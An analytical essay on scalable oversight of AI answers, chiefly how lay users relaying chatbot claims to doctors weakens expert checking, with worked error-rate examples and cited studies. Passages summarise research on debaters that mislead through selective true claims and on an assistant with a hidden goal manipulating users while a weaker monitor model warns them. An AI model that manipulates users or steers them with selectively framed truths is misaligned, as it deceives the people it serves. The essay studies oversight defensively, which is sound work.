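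Debate assumes that the judge hears an opposing case. Suppose a patient has two chatbots argue about whether a lump needs a biopsy, finds the case against it more convincing, and tells the doctor only that case. The doctor now hears one side, as a judge does in consultancy, but is less able to assess it. A consultancy judge can press the consultant on weak points, can see quotations marked as genuine, and knows that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The doctor can't tell whether the argument survived an objection because it was sound or because the patient didn't understand the objection.

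The patient could also tell the doctor that this side won the debate. If lay judges of debates are usually right, that is some evidence that the side is correct. But the patient has then done the checking, and the doctor is only relying on the patient's verdict. The report could even do harm if the doctor concludes from it that the argument has already been properly checked.

*Who chooses what to check.* Debaters have opposite stakes in the result, so one of them always gains by pointing to the error. A patient who hopes to avoid surgery has no opponent and may mention only the reassuring half of an answer, perhaps without meaning to. In the prime-number example, this is like letting someone who wants the total accepted choose which half to check at every step. The user also decides whether the expert hears about the claim at all, whereas researchers make that choice in oversight experiments.

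### Two error rates and where relaying enters

Zhang and colleagues' theory shows more precisely what can go wrong. In their running example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two places at once. In each round, the organiser picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

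Two error rates determine how much a passed check is worth. One is the false-pass rate *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The other is the rate of human mistakes. If the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, that rate is at most 1 − *c*. Together they cap the chance that a false claim passes a round:

*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

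Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/*p*. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.9, then *p* is 0.55, and six passed checks bring the risk below 5%. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict, *q* is 0.99, because a random draw will usually miss the conflict, and the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk below 5%.

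This guarantee holds however cleverly the model lies, but a lay intermediary can break it. If the user chooses which requirements to show the organiser, the draw is no longer random. If the user shows only requirements that hold, *q* rises to 1. Then *p* is also 1, and passed checks add no evidence, however many there are. If the organiser works from the user's copy of the records, copying errors lower *c* just as the organiser's own mistakes do. The theory also requires the claim to stay the same throughout, and a revised claim needs a new review. If the user rewords the claim, the organiser may be checking something the model never said.

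Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that a true claim will pass also depends on the chance that the model supplies what the check needs. If the user answers in the model's place and can't find the right entry, the check may reject a correct schedule.

Clarifications do not count as evidence in this theory. When a doctor asks a patient what else the chatbot said, the answer may suggest what to examine, but only the examination provides evidence about the claim. The guarantee holds no matter who delivered the claim, as long as the expert chooses the test and has independent records. That is why the ophthalmologist could rule out a detached retina without knowing about ChatGPT. But nobody has measured *q* or *c* for doctors, and Zhang and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

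### Bias and framing when the checker sees everything

A judge with direct access can still be biased. Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge should ideally not know which answer the model favours, since people look for support for what they already believe. A relayed claim usually begins with the model's answer, so the judge usually does know.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language, with help from a model that they knew was usually right. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong, and that benefit is lost when a user reports only one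 side.

In the second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Conscientious patients may do similar research before an appointment. If the effect holds for them, they would present a false claim with more conviction than patients who hadn't checked it.

The wording of an argument can also influence a judge who has read the whole debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used professional jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or early framing meant to anchor the judge. Using such a technique moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the right person.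 None of the four techniques had a significant effect on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the technique also swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller.

Relaying could help here. A patient who sums up a long answer in one sentence removes the extra length and probably most of the jargon. The summary would still anchor the doctor, perhaps more strongly than the full answer would, because it leaves only one suggestion. Nobody seems to have compared how persuasive a model's argument is before and after a layperson retells it.

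A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can choose, frame and order true claims to serve a hidden aim while the judge still reaches the correct verdict. Small biases in what the debater reports barely change its chance of winning, but the information they convey to the judge can add up over many rounds. Holland and colleagues also cite Hu and colleagues (2026) on how language models can manipulate beliefs through their use of evidence, without direct falsehoods.

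The Sichuan chatbot's tendency to favour tests followed the same pattern, although nobody has shown that it served a hidden aim. Holland and colleagues suggest having the opponent look for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which requires a long record of what the debater said. A doctor who hears one sentence relayed by a patient has no such record, and the patient may have passed on only part of an already selective output.

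### Is relaying only a problem after training?

A defender of these methods could reply that none of this counts against them. Irving and colleagues describe alignment as a "training-time problem". The debates take place while developers train the model, and the judges are either people who read every word or a reward model that has learned to predict those people's verdicts. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. If training worked, the patient receives an honest answer. If the patient then garbles it, that is a communication problem, like misremembering a leaflet.

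This defence is mostly right. A garbled account in a clinic doesn't make a hired judge who saw the full debate less accurate, and poor relaying is no reason to stop using debate in training. But the defence applies only if developers use debate. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such protocols in production. So we can't assume that the chatbot a patient consults learned to be honest this way.

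Developers can also train models on feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up. A patient usually gives that rating before seeing a doctor, so it mainly reflects how convincing the answer was. If the patient later types that the doctor disagreed, the developer gets the doctor's verdict through a layperson, who may garble it just as easily as they may garble the chatbot's answer. This reply to the defence holds only as far as the developer lets such feedback influence training. If the developer leaves it out, or pays experts to read the conversations, the defence stands.

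Oversight also continues after release. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish methods for training a model to be honest from methods for detecting its false statements once it is in use. In some systems that detect errors during use, the checker sees the model's output directly. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026) describes reviewers who correct AI-written medication instructions and supervisors who watch for recurring failures. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a separate model monitors the user's conversation to help protect the user from manipulation. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using AI to help the volunteers who rate fact-checking notes on social media.

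Relaying doesn't affect these systems, though they have other weaknesses. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, warns that reviewers who are overloaded or reading fluent text tend to approve outputs without really checking them.

A person who consults a chatbot at home has no such reviewer unless the company provides one. OpenAI and Anthropic both encourage users to discuss medical questions with a doctor, so the doctor becomes a checker after release and depends on what the user passes on. This is the strongest reply to the defence, and it applies whenever a company relies on an expert to catch its model's mistakes, however it trained the model. The reply is much weaker if the answers would be safe enough without the expert.

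Companies may also learn about failures from users who report them. These reports are relayed claims, and the company is the checker. Unlike a doctor, the company may still have the conversation, so its staff can read exactly what the model wrote and ask it new questions. Inaccuracies in the report then do little damage, provided it identifies the right conversation.

The bigger problem with these reports is that people report only the failures they notice. A false alarm that a doctor rules out may never reach the company. The eye patient, for example, may well have gone home thinking ChatGPT had been sensibly cautious, and so had nothing to report.

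## How much checking is left when a lay user carries the output?

When a company relies on doctors to catch its chatbot's mistakes, three things have to happen before a doctor can correct one. The user must bring the wrong claim, the claim must arrive with what the doctor needs to judge it, and the doctor must recognise that it is wrong. The share of wrong answers that experts catch is therefore a product:

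share caught = *r* × *f* × *d*

Here *r* is the chance that a user carries a wrong answer to an expert, *f* (fidelity) is the chance that what the expert needs reaches them intact, and *d* is the expert's detection rate with direct access. Treating the patient correctly without hearing the claim doesn't count as catching the error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong:

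| Step | Assumed chance | Wrong answers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong answer | | 100 |
| The user carries it to an expert | 40% | 40 |
| What the expert needs survives | 60% | 24 |
| The expert recognises the error | 90% | about 22 |

A test in which the expert reads all 1,000 answers would suggest that 90 errors get caught, about four times the 22 caught when a lay user carries the output. Of the 78 errors missed in that case, 60 never reached the expert, 16 were garbled when they did, and the expert overlooked only two or three. A perfect expert would raise the number caught from 22 to 24.

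The example assumes that experts never catch a garbled claim, which is too pessimistic for medicine, where a doctor can examine the patient. If doctors caught half of the garbled claims, they would catch about 30 claims in total. However good they were, they could not catch more than 40, because users never told them about the other 60.

A detection rate of 90% may also be too high. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. The doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal adequately with the errors. That puts detection at roughly 25% to 35%, even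 though the doctors could see the whole draft. At a 30% detection rate, the chain would catch seven errors out of 100.

Experts can catch many more errors when they know what the text should say. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor correcting a note usually remembers the conversation. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. An expert who hears a relayed claim has the same difficulty with whatever the user left out.

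### What experts can't learn from the claims they see

Users carry right answers to experts too, so the error rate an expert sees can differ from the model's. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. If users carry 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones to an expert, the expert sees 40 wrong answers and 180 right ones, an error rate of 18%. If users instead carry 20% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, the expert sees 20 wrong answers and 360 right ones, an error rate of 5%. The first rate is more than three times the second, although the model's true error rate is 10% in both cases.

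The AI claims that patients bring to doctors could be less or more accurate than the AI's answers overall. Frightened patients may bring the most alarming suggestions, which are often wrong. Patients who check every answer with a second chatbot may drop the ones that fail, and their doctors would then see a selection that makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

Users may also keep right and wrong claims at similar rates, like the participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues. If those participants took all their conditions from the chatbot, they were only about 1.2 times as likely to keep a right suggestion as a wrong one. At that ratio, if 10% of a model's claims were wrong, about 8% of the claims that reached an expert would be wrong. Patients may choose differently, though, when deciding what to raise with a doctor.

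Users also have little evidence to help them identify good answers. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, scored 11,055 free-text legal answers from 15 models. An answer's relevance to the question was almost uncorrelated with its correctness (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

An expert's impression of a model is distorted further because the expert counts only the errors they notice. In the first scenario above, the expert notices about 22 errors in 220 claims and would put the error rate at 10%. This is correct only because users brought too many wrong answers and the expert missed nearly half of them, and the two effects cancel out. In the second scenario, the expert notices about 11 errors in 380 claims and would put the rate at 3%.

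So the low opinion that doctors in the Saudi survey had of patients' AI information reflected which answers patients chose to bring and how they retold them, as well as how accurate the models were. The same was true of the curl maintainers' early view of AI-assisted reports. Experts' impressions are also a poor way to track whether models are improving. If a new model makes half as many mistakes but patients stop bringing the answers they feel sure of, doctors may see no improvement.

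A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose the expert has direct access to the model's logs and reads 220 answers drawn at random. About 22 will be wrong, and the expert will notice 20 of them. That gives an estimated error rate of 9%, give or take four percentage points. The expert also finds nearly as many errors as in the 220 relayed claims. One remaining advantage of relayed claims is that they probably include more of the answers users were about to act on.

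### What happens when the expert runs short of time

Assuming each claim takes three minutes to check, the 220 claims take 11 hours, or about half an hour for each error caught. If users mostly bring right answers, as in the second scenario, the 380 claims take 19 hours, or about an hour and three quarters for each error caught. The checking could take longer. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, and at that pace the 220 claims would take 16.5 hours.

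Now suppose the expert has only those 11 hours while the number of claims grows. The expert can check 220 claims properly and accept the rest unchecked, or check every claim faster. Comparing these options requires a guess about how detection depends on time. A simple one is that each minute of checking has the same chance of exposing an error the expert has not yet found. If three minutes exposes 90% of errors, then a minute and a half exposes 68% and 45 seconds exposes 44%.

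| Claims to check in 11 hours | Errors caught if the expert checks only 220 claims | Errors caught if the expert checks every claim faster |
|---|---|---|
| 220 (from 1,000 answers) | 22 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| 440 (from 2,000 answers) | 22 of 200 | 33 of 200 |
| 880 (from 4,000 answers) | 22 of 400 | 42 of 400 |

An expert who speeds up catches more errors in total, but the share caught falls from 22% to about 10%, and the number of uncaught errors rises from 78 to 358. Because the total caught goes up, the system may seem to the expert to be working better than ever. The faster method may also do worse in practice than it does here. If it takes two minutes just to open the patient's record, a 45-second check may find nothing.

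Zhang and colleagues' theory of step-by-step checking includes a similar limit. They assume a person's reliability depends on effort, expertise and the difficulty of each check, so if total effort is fixed, more checks mean less effort for each. Every extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. In the earlier example of six checks, each carried out correctly 90% of the time, the theory guarantees a true claim only a 53% chance of passing them all, even if the model always answers adequately.

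Splitting a hard check into small ones can still help if each small check is much easier. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a person can verify a large multiplication with five small random checks, but could not redo it with the same total effort. But they assumed the difficulty of each task and did not measure it with people.

### When the expert makes the same mistake as the model

The formula holds as long as each chance describes the claims that got through the previous step. The example doesn't quite meet this condition, because it takes *d* from a test on all wrong answers. The expert's 90% may not apply to the errors that remain, particularly if the same cases are hard for both experts and models.

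*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with an invented hospital. Its clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and its model in 7.5%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.7%. Because the clinicians are also wrong in a fifth of the cases that the model gets wrong, they can catch at most 80% of its errors, which is less than the 90.5% a manager might expect from their overall accuracy.

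The real overlap between doctors' and models' errors may be larger. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with thousands of doctors and trainee doctors on 2,133 written cases. A single doctor working without AI listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, depending on the model. Zöller and colleagues rightly stress that doctors correctly diagnosed many of the cases the models missed, but the drop of about a third matters more for our chain. If the same drop applied to the expert in the example, detection would fall from 90% to 60%, and the expert would catch 14 errors instead of 22.

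Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes may be the hardest for people to catch. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. A majority of the senior doctors was right in 23 of the 36 cases that Claude got right, and in none of the four it got wrong. Four cases are too few to prove much, but if the doctors' errors were unrelated to Claude's, this result would occur less than 3% of the time.

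The overlap can grow if the expert also consults a language model. If the patient asked ChatGPT and the doctor asks Claude, agreement between the two models looks like independent confirmation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

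To use this in the chain, we need to know how often a second model repeats the first one's error. On the first set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer in about 24% of the cases where at least one was wrong, and in about 60% of the cases where both were wrong. If each model makes 100 mistakes, they must both miss about 57 questions and give the same wrong answer to 34 of them. (Together they miss 143 different questions, and 34 is 24% of 143 and 60% of 57.) So the second model repeats roughly a third of the first one's errors. This assumes that the two models are equally accurate, which many of the pairs were not.

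Suppose the expert accepts any wrong claim that their own model repeats, and catches 90% of the other wrong claims. Of the 24 wrong claims that reach the expert intact, the expert's model repeats about eight, and the expert catches about 14 of the remaining 16.

The choice of second model makes a big difference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and give examples of pairs on a set of graduate-level science questions. Among the answers where at least one model was wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer as rarely as 2% of the time for one pair and as often as 47% for another. By the same reasoning as before, the second model would repeat between about 4% and 52% of the first one's errors:

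| How the expert checks the 24 intact wrong claims | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Alone, with mistakes unrelated to the model's | 22 |
| Alone, with the drop in accuracy that Zöller and colleagues found | 14 |
| With a second model that repeats 4% of the errors | 21 |
| With a second model that repeats a third of the errors | 14 |
| With a second model that repeats 52% of the errors | 10 |

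The second model looks harmful in these figures because the expert was so good without it. An expert who catches only 30% of errors alone, like the doctors who reviewed AI drafts, would catch seven of the 24. If a different answer from the second model always alerted them to a problem, they would catch 16. By the same arithmetic, a second model that repeats a third of the errors helps experts who would catch fewer than about two thirds alone and makes better experts catch fewer. It will also sometimes contradict a right answer, which takes time to resolve.

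How often models make the same mistake also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer the same questions independently. All four gave the same wrong answer on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions from a broad knowledge test, but on none of 60 competition maths problems. The science and knowledge figures may be too high. The models' majority answer was right on only 37% of the science questions and 46% of the knowledge questions, which is low for such models, so the way Liu obtained or scored the answers may have created some of the errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a much smaller test, found that four models all missed 6 of 46 science questions. Models from different developers were often confident in the wrong answers they shared, so an expert can't rely on a model's confidence to expose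 a shared mistake.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. In the Colombian study, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

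Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions, where two models can easily choose the same wrong option. Open-ended medical answers can differ in more ways. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and describes the overlap between models as low. The published average implies that two models shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases, whereas two random sets of 100 from a benchmark of 1,000 cases would share only about ten.

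All these studies had the models answer separately. An expert who types in the patient's claim and asks whether it is right gives up some of that independence. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a model answered either before or after a clinician. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Models also influence doctors. In another trial they cite, doctors who received wrong recommendations from a model were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in AI.

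### When the user notices the mistake

Users can lose information when they carry an AI's output to an expert, but they can also catch errors that the expert would miss. In LiveMedBench, the most common problem with the leading models' worst answers was that they didn't account for the patient's circumstances, such as other illnesses or drugs the patient can't take. This accounted for 35% to 48% of the failures examined. Patients usually know these facts, as litigants know what happened in their dispute, but they may not realise which ones matter.

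Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong answers conflict with something the user knows first-hand, and that the user notices. In half of these cases, the user dismisses the answer. In the other half, the user takes it to an expert and explains what doesn't fit, and the expert catches 90%. The other 70 wrong answers go through the chain as before:

- users catch 15 errors themselves
- experts catch about 14 that users have flagged
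- experts catch about 15 of the rest

The total is 44, twice the original figure. Users will also see conflicts where there are none. If they saw a false conflict in 5% of the 900 right answers and dismissed half of those answers, they would discard about 22 right answers.

First-hand knowledge is especially valuable because it doesn't come from a language model. Two chatbots may make the same mistake about a drug, but a patient who took it last year and came out in a rash has evidence that came from neither of them. The patient's account is no longer independent if the model changes it, as it did with the eye patient. Users with no first-hand evidence can't provide this check, so the original figure of 22 still applies to them.

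### Which numbers matter most

Every input in the example is a guess, and some are better informed than others:

| Input | Value in the example | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that users carry to an expert | 40% | None for individual answers. At most 37% of AI users in the rare-disease survey had ever discussed AI information with a clinician |
| Carried claims that arrive intact | 60% | In the Oxford trial, at most 53% of GPT-4o's success in naming a relevant condition survived into users' written answers |
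| Errors that experts detect with direct access | 90% | About 30% for AI-drafted replies and 88% for speech-recognition notes |
| Checking time | 3 minutes | 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note |
| Errors that a second model repeats | None at first, then a third | Derived from multiple-choice tests, with a wide range between pairs of models |

The formula multiplies three chances, so halving any one of them halves the number of errors caught. But some of the guesses could be further off than others. Raising detection from 30% to 90% increases the number of errors caught from 7 to 22, and raising fidelity from 30% to 90% increases it from 11 to 32. The carrying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which would put the number caught between 5 and 43.

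So the result depends most on the input with the least evidence. To measure it, researchers would have to collect the answers that people received at home, establish which were wrong, and then find out which of those the users mentioned to an expert. Surveys can't do this, because respondents usually don't know which of their chatbot's answers were wrong. Even the overlap between doctors' and models' errors, which is easier to study, takes a lot of data to measure. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital adopt a model only if an audit clearly shows that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as chance predicts. At the error rates in their example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

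## What would make relayed claims easier to check?

In the example with 100 wrong answers, experts caught only 22, because nearly all of the others never reached an expert or arrived garbled. The same invented numbers show how much a remedy could achieve if it worked perfectly:

| Change to the example | Errors caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Every claim that reaches an expert arrives intact | 36 |
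| Users take twice as many wrong answers to an expert | 43 |
| Both changes | 72 |

The expert would need time to check the extra claims, so real gains would be smaller. A remedy can also backfire by anchoring the expert to the model's answer, revealing private information or letting the model argue for that answer.

### Sending the conversation to the expert

An expert who receives the whole conversation can see what the user typed as well as what the model answered. A primary care clinic in Boston tried this between April and November 2025 with AMIE, a Google chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, The Lancet, October 2026) describes how patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint, showed patients a summary of their answers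 so they could correct mistakes, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Staff then sent the doctor the transcript and an automatic summary. Of the 100 patients who finished the conversation, 98 went to their appointment.

Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's first suggestion matched it in 56% of cases, one of its top three in 75%, and one of its top seven in 90%. These figures may be slightly too high, because in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. Those diagnoses rested on the judgement of a clinician who had often received AMIE's list and could have anchored on it.

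How the doctors used the transcripts matters more for relaying. They returned surveys about 60 visits. For 16, they had no chance to read the transcript or summary, partly because staff had to email it by hand. Of the other 44, they found it helpful in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25, but the study can't show whether the changes were improvements. In interviews, doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering facts and more of it verifying them.

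The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the transcripts improved diagnosis or saved time. The claim in the title of Google's announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), is based on what patients and doctors said about their own visits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the research and employs many of the researchers.

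A supervising doctor also watched every conversation live and spoke to the patient afterwards. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors never had to stop a conversation but corrected or added to as many as six. *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* (Hits Radio) lists these as one made-up statement and five additions of clinical information. It also says a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so these counts come from relatively safe cases.

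The trial by Tao and colleagues did have a comparison group, and the chatbot's reports shortened consultations. Specialists also rated the coordination of care more than twice as highly with these reports as with the control reports, but the control reports were nearly empty and so easy to improve on. The results were equivalent whether or not staff helped patients use the chatbot. According to *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, 56 of the 72 doctors who found the chatbot useful named history-taking among its most valuable features. The main outcomes in Tao's trial were time, coordination and communication, not how many of the chatbot's mistakes the specialists caught.

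Both chatbots interviewed patients specifically so that a doctor could read the result, but a conversation with ChatGPT at home may go on for weeks and cover things the patient would never tell a doctor. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026), a study of a Chinese lymphoma forum, mentions a member who uploaded embarrassing pictures to a chatbot to monitor their bowel movements and did not feel comfortable sending them to a doctor. If chatbots forwarded every conversation automatically, people like this might stop asking. Fewer than half of the Boston patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, although all had agreed to take part. *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (Harvard Law Today, 2026) warns that sharing medical records with an AI can expose people to new risks, and forwarding a transcript creates another copy that has to be protected.

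Letting users choose what to send protects their privacy, but it means the expert again sees only what they selected. A reasonable compromise would be to send the user's first description of the problem and the full answer they want checked. The first description is the closest thing to a record of what the user noticed before the model influenced them.

### A note written for the expert

Doctors have little time to read even an excerpt. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) says routine primary care visits typically last 15 to 20 minutes in the United States, and often ten minutes or less in Britain and Japan. At 240 words a minute, reading a 2,400-word conversation would take ten minutes, which is an entire British appointment. The specialists in Tao and colleagues' study read their reports in about 15 seconds.

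The model could instead write a short note for the expert with four parts:

- the facts the user gave, in the user's own words
- the alternatives the model considered, and why it ranked them lower
- how confident the model is
- what finding would show that it is wrong

The ophthalmologist would have learned from such a note that the patient had noticed brief, mild disturbances, that ChatGPT had raised the possibility of a detached retina, and that a retinal exam could rule it out.

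No experiment seems to have tested a note with all four parts. The closest is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, which compared a control chatbot with a Gemini agent that leads users through structured preparation for a visit. A clinical evaluation suggested that the structured agent was more useful and still highly reliable, and its users felt better prepared. These outcomes don't show whether a doctor who reads the result of that preparation catches more of the model's errors.

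Deciding what to put first is also hard. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) describes this problem in family doctors' written requests to specialists. A good request covers the clinical details but gives priority to what the specialist needs to know. Stanford's specialists write templates for these requests, but keeping them up to date takes a lot of work. If experts also wrote the template for AI notes, the model would have less control over what the notes leave out.

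The confidence line may do more harm than good. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right, and that higher confidence was not associated with better accuracy. An expert who relied on such a figure would trust right and wrong claims equally. Developers should leave the confidence line out unless they have shown that it tracks accuracy.

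A more basic objection is that the expert starts from an account written by the system under review. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a model's draft can become the default. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 patient questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing drafts from GPT-4o. When they could edit a draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that such answers "can manipulate our thinking". The published averages imply that the surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged.

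The drafts were mostly good. Other doctors rated answers that started from a draft as more accurate, more complete and safer than those written from scratch. So it was reasonable for the surgeons to accept most of the drafts. But a consistent bias in them would have passed through too, as the Sichuan chatbot's preference for tests did.

Some safeguards take little effort. Software can copy the user's facts from the conversation word for word, so the model can't reword them. Staff can also compare a random selection of notes with the full conversations, if users agree. If they check 60 notes and find no distortion, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of notes are distorted.

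These checks offer less protection against a model that is trying to mislead. Such a model could quote the user accurately, leave out a symptom that doesn't fit its claim, and suggest a test that the claim would pass even if false. The expert should therefore also choose at least one other test.

Another option is to show the model's advice only to the expert. Brodeur and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which AMIE took the patient's history but gave its suggested diagnoses and plan only to a supervising doctor. It did this better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors. With this arrangement, patients have no claim to relay, but they also get no answer, and many would ask another chatbot.

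### Asking about AI without blame

Transcripts and notes help only if the expert knows the patient used a chatbot. InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), written for Australian family doctors, recommends asking every patient directly whether they used one and not dismissing the answer. Emily Kirkpatrick, a lecturer in medical AI, suggests doctors then acknowledge the patient's effort, ask what they typed and why, compare the AI's conclusions with the history and examination, and agree on a plan. David Fraile-Navarro, a researcher trained as a family doctor, asks patients to bring the conversation so they can look at it together.

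This advice addresses disclosure and, when the patient shows the conversation, fidelity. There is little evidence that it works. Kirkpatrick can remember only one patient who volunteered that they had used AI, but finds that patients are upfront when she asks. That is one doctor's experience, and she can't tell which patients have used AI but deny it.

A doctor's question should be enough to prompt patients who forgot to mention a chatbot, but those who fear the doctor's reaction may still not mention it. On the lymphoma forum, one member told others to weigh AI answers against the doctor's plan but never to use them to confront the doctor. Clinicians who appeared on the forum rarely mentioned patients' AI use, and were mostly unfavourable when they did. Patients who have absorbed that attitude may not trust a friendly question from one doctor.

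It seems best for the doctor to take the history first and ask about AI before deciding on tests or treatment, because an early suggestion is more likely to anchor the doctor. If the patient has used a chatbot, the doctor can then go back and ask what they noticed before consulting it. The question takes seconds when the answer is no, and a clinic could put it on a form patients fill in beforehand. Discussing a yes can take several minutes, which is too long for a doctor whose consultations last three minutes.

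### Helping the user before they pass the claim on

A second model could protect the user during the conversation. *LLM Wardens* tested this with 120 people who each made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to pick the weaker candidate. For some participants, a less capable model (the warden) monitored the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation.

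People chose what the manipulative assistant wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the decisions but only 19 in hiring, where it was not statistically significant. In simulations with AI models as the users, even wardens much weaker than the manipulator cut its success rate by 21 points on average. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, where the checker is usually weaker than the system it checks.

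The warden also made people suspicious of honest assistants, and the share of good decisions with those assistants fell by 8.6 points. If a bad decision does equal harm with either kind of assistant, a warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five involves a manipulative model (8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) = 20%). The real threshold may be lower, since some false alarms did little damage. For instance, people who refused to give the coding agent a whole folder usually offered it the specific files it needed.

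Probably far fewer than one in five conversations with health chatbots involve deliberate manipulation, so a warden for these conversations would have to raise fewer false alarms. The warnings in this experiment were about steering, but most of the losses in the Oxford trial came from missing facts and poorly chosen suggestions, so the warden would also need to look for those. It could point out that the user hasn't said how suddenly a headache began, or that the answer named two other conditions worth mentioning to a doctor. The experiment did not test this kind of help or include any medical decisions.

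Other patients can help too. The lymphoma forum that He studied has more than 166,000 members, many with years of experience with the disease. In 337 threads since ChatGPT's release where someone brought up AI, members responded at least partly to what the person needed in 81.6%, but said nothing about the AI or its output in 73.3%. Even in the 76 threads where someone asked members to weigh conflicting sources, usually including an AI's answer, they didn't address the AI in 71.1%.

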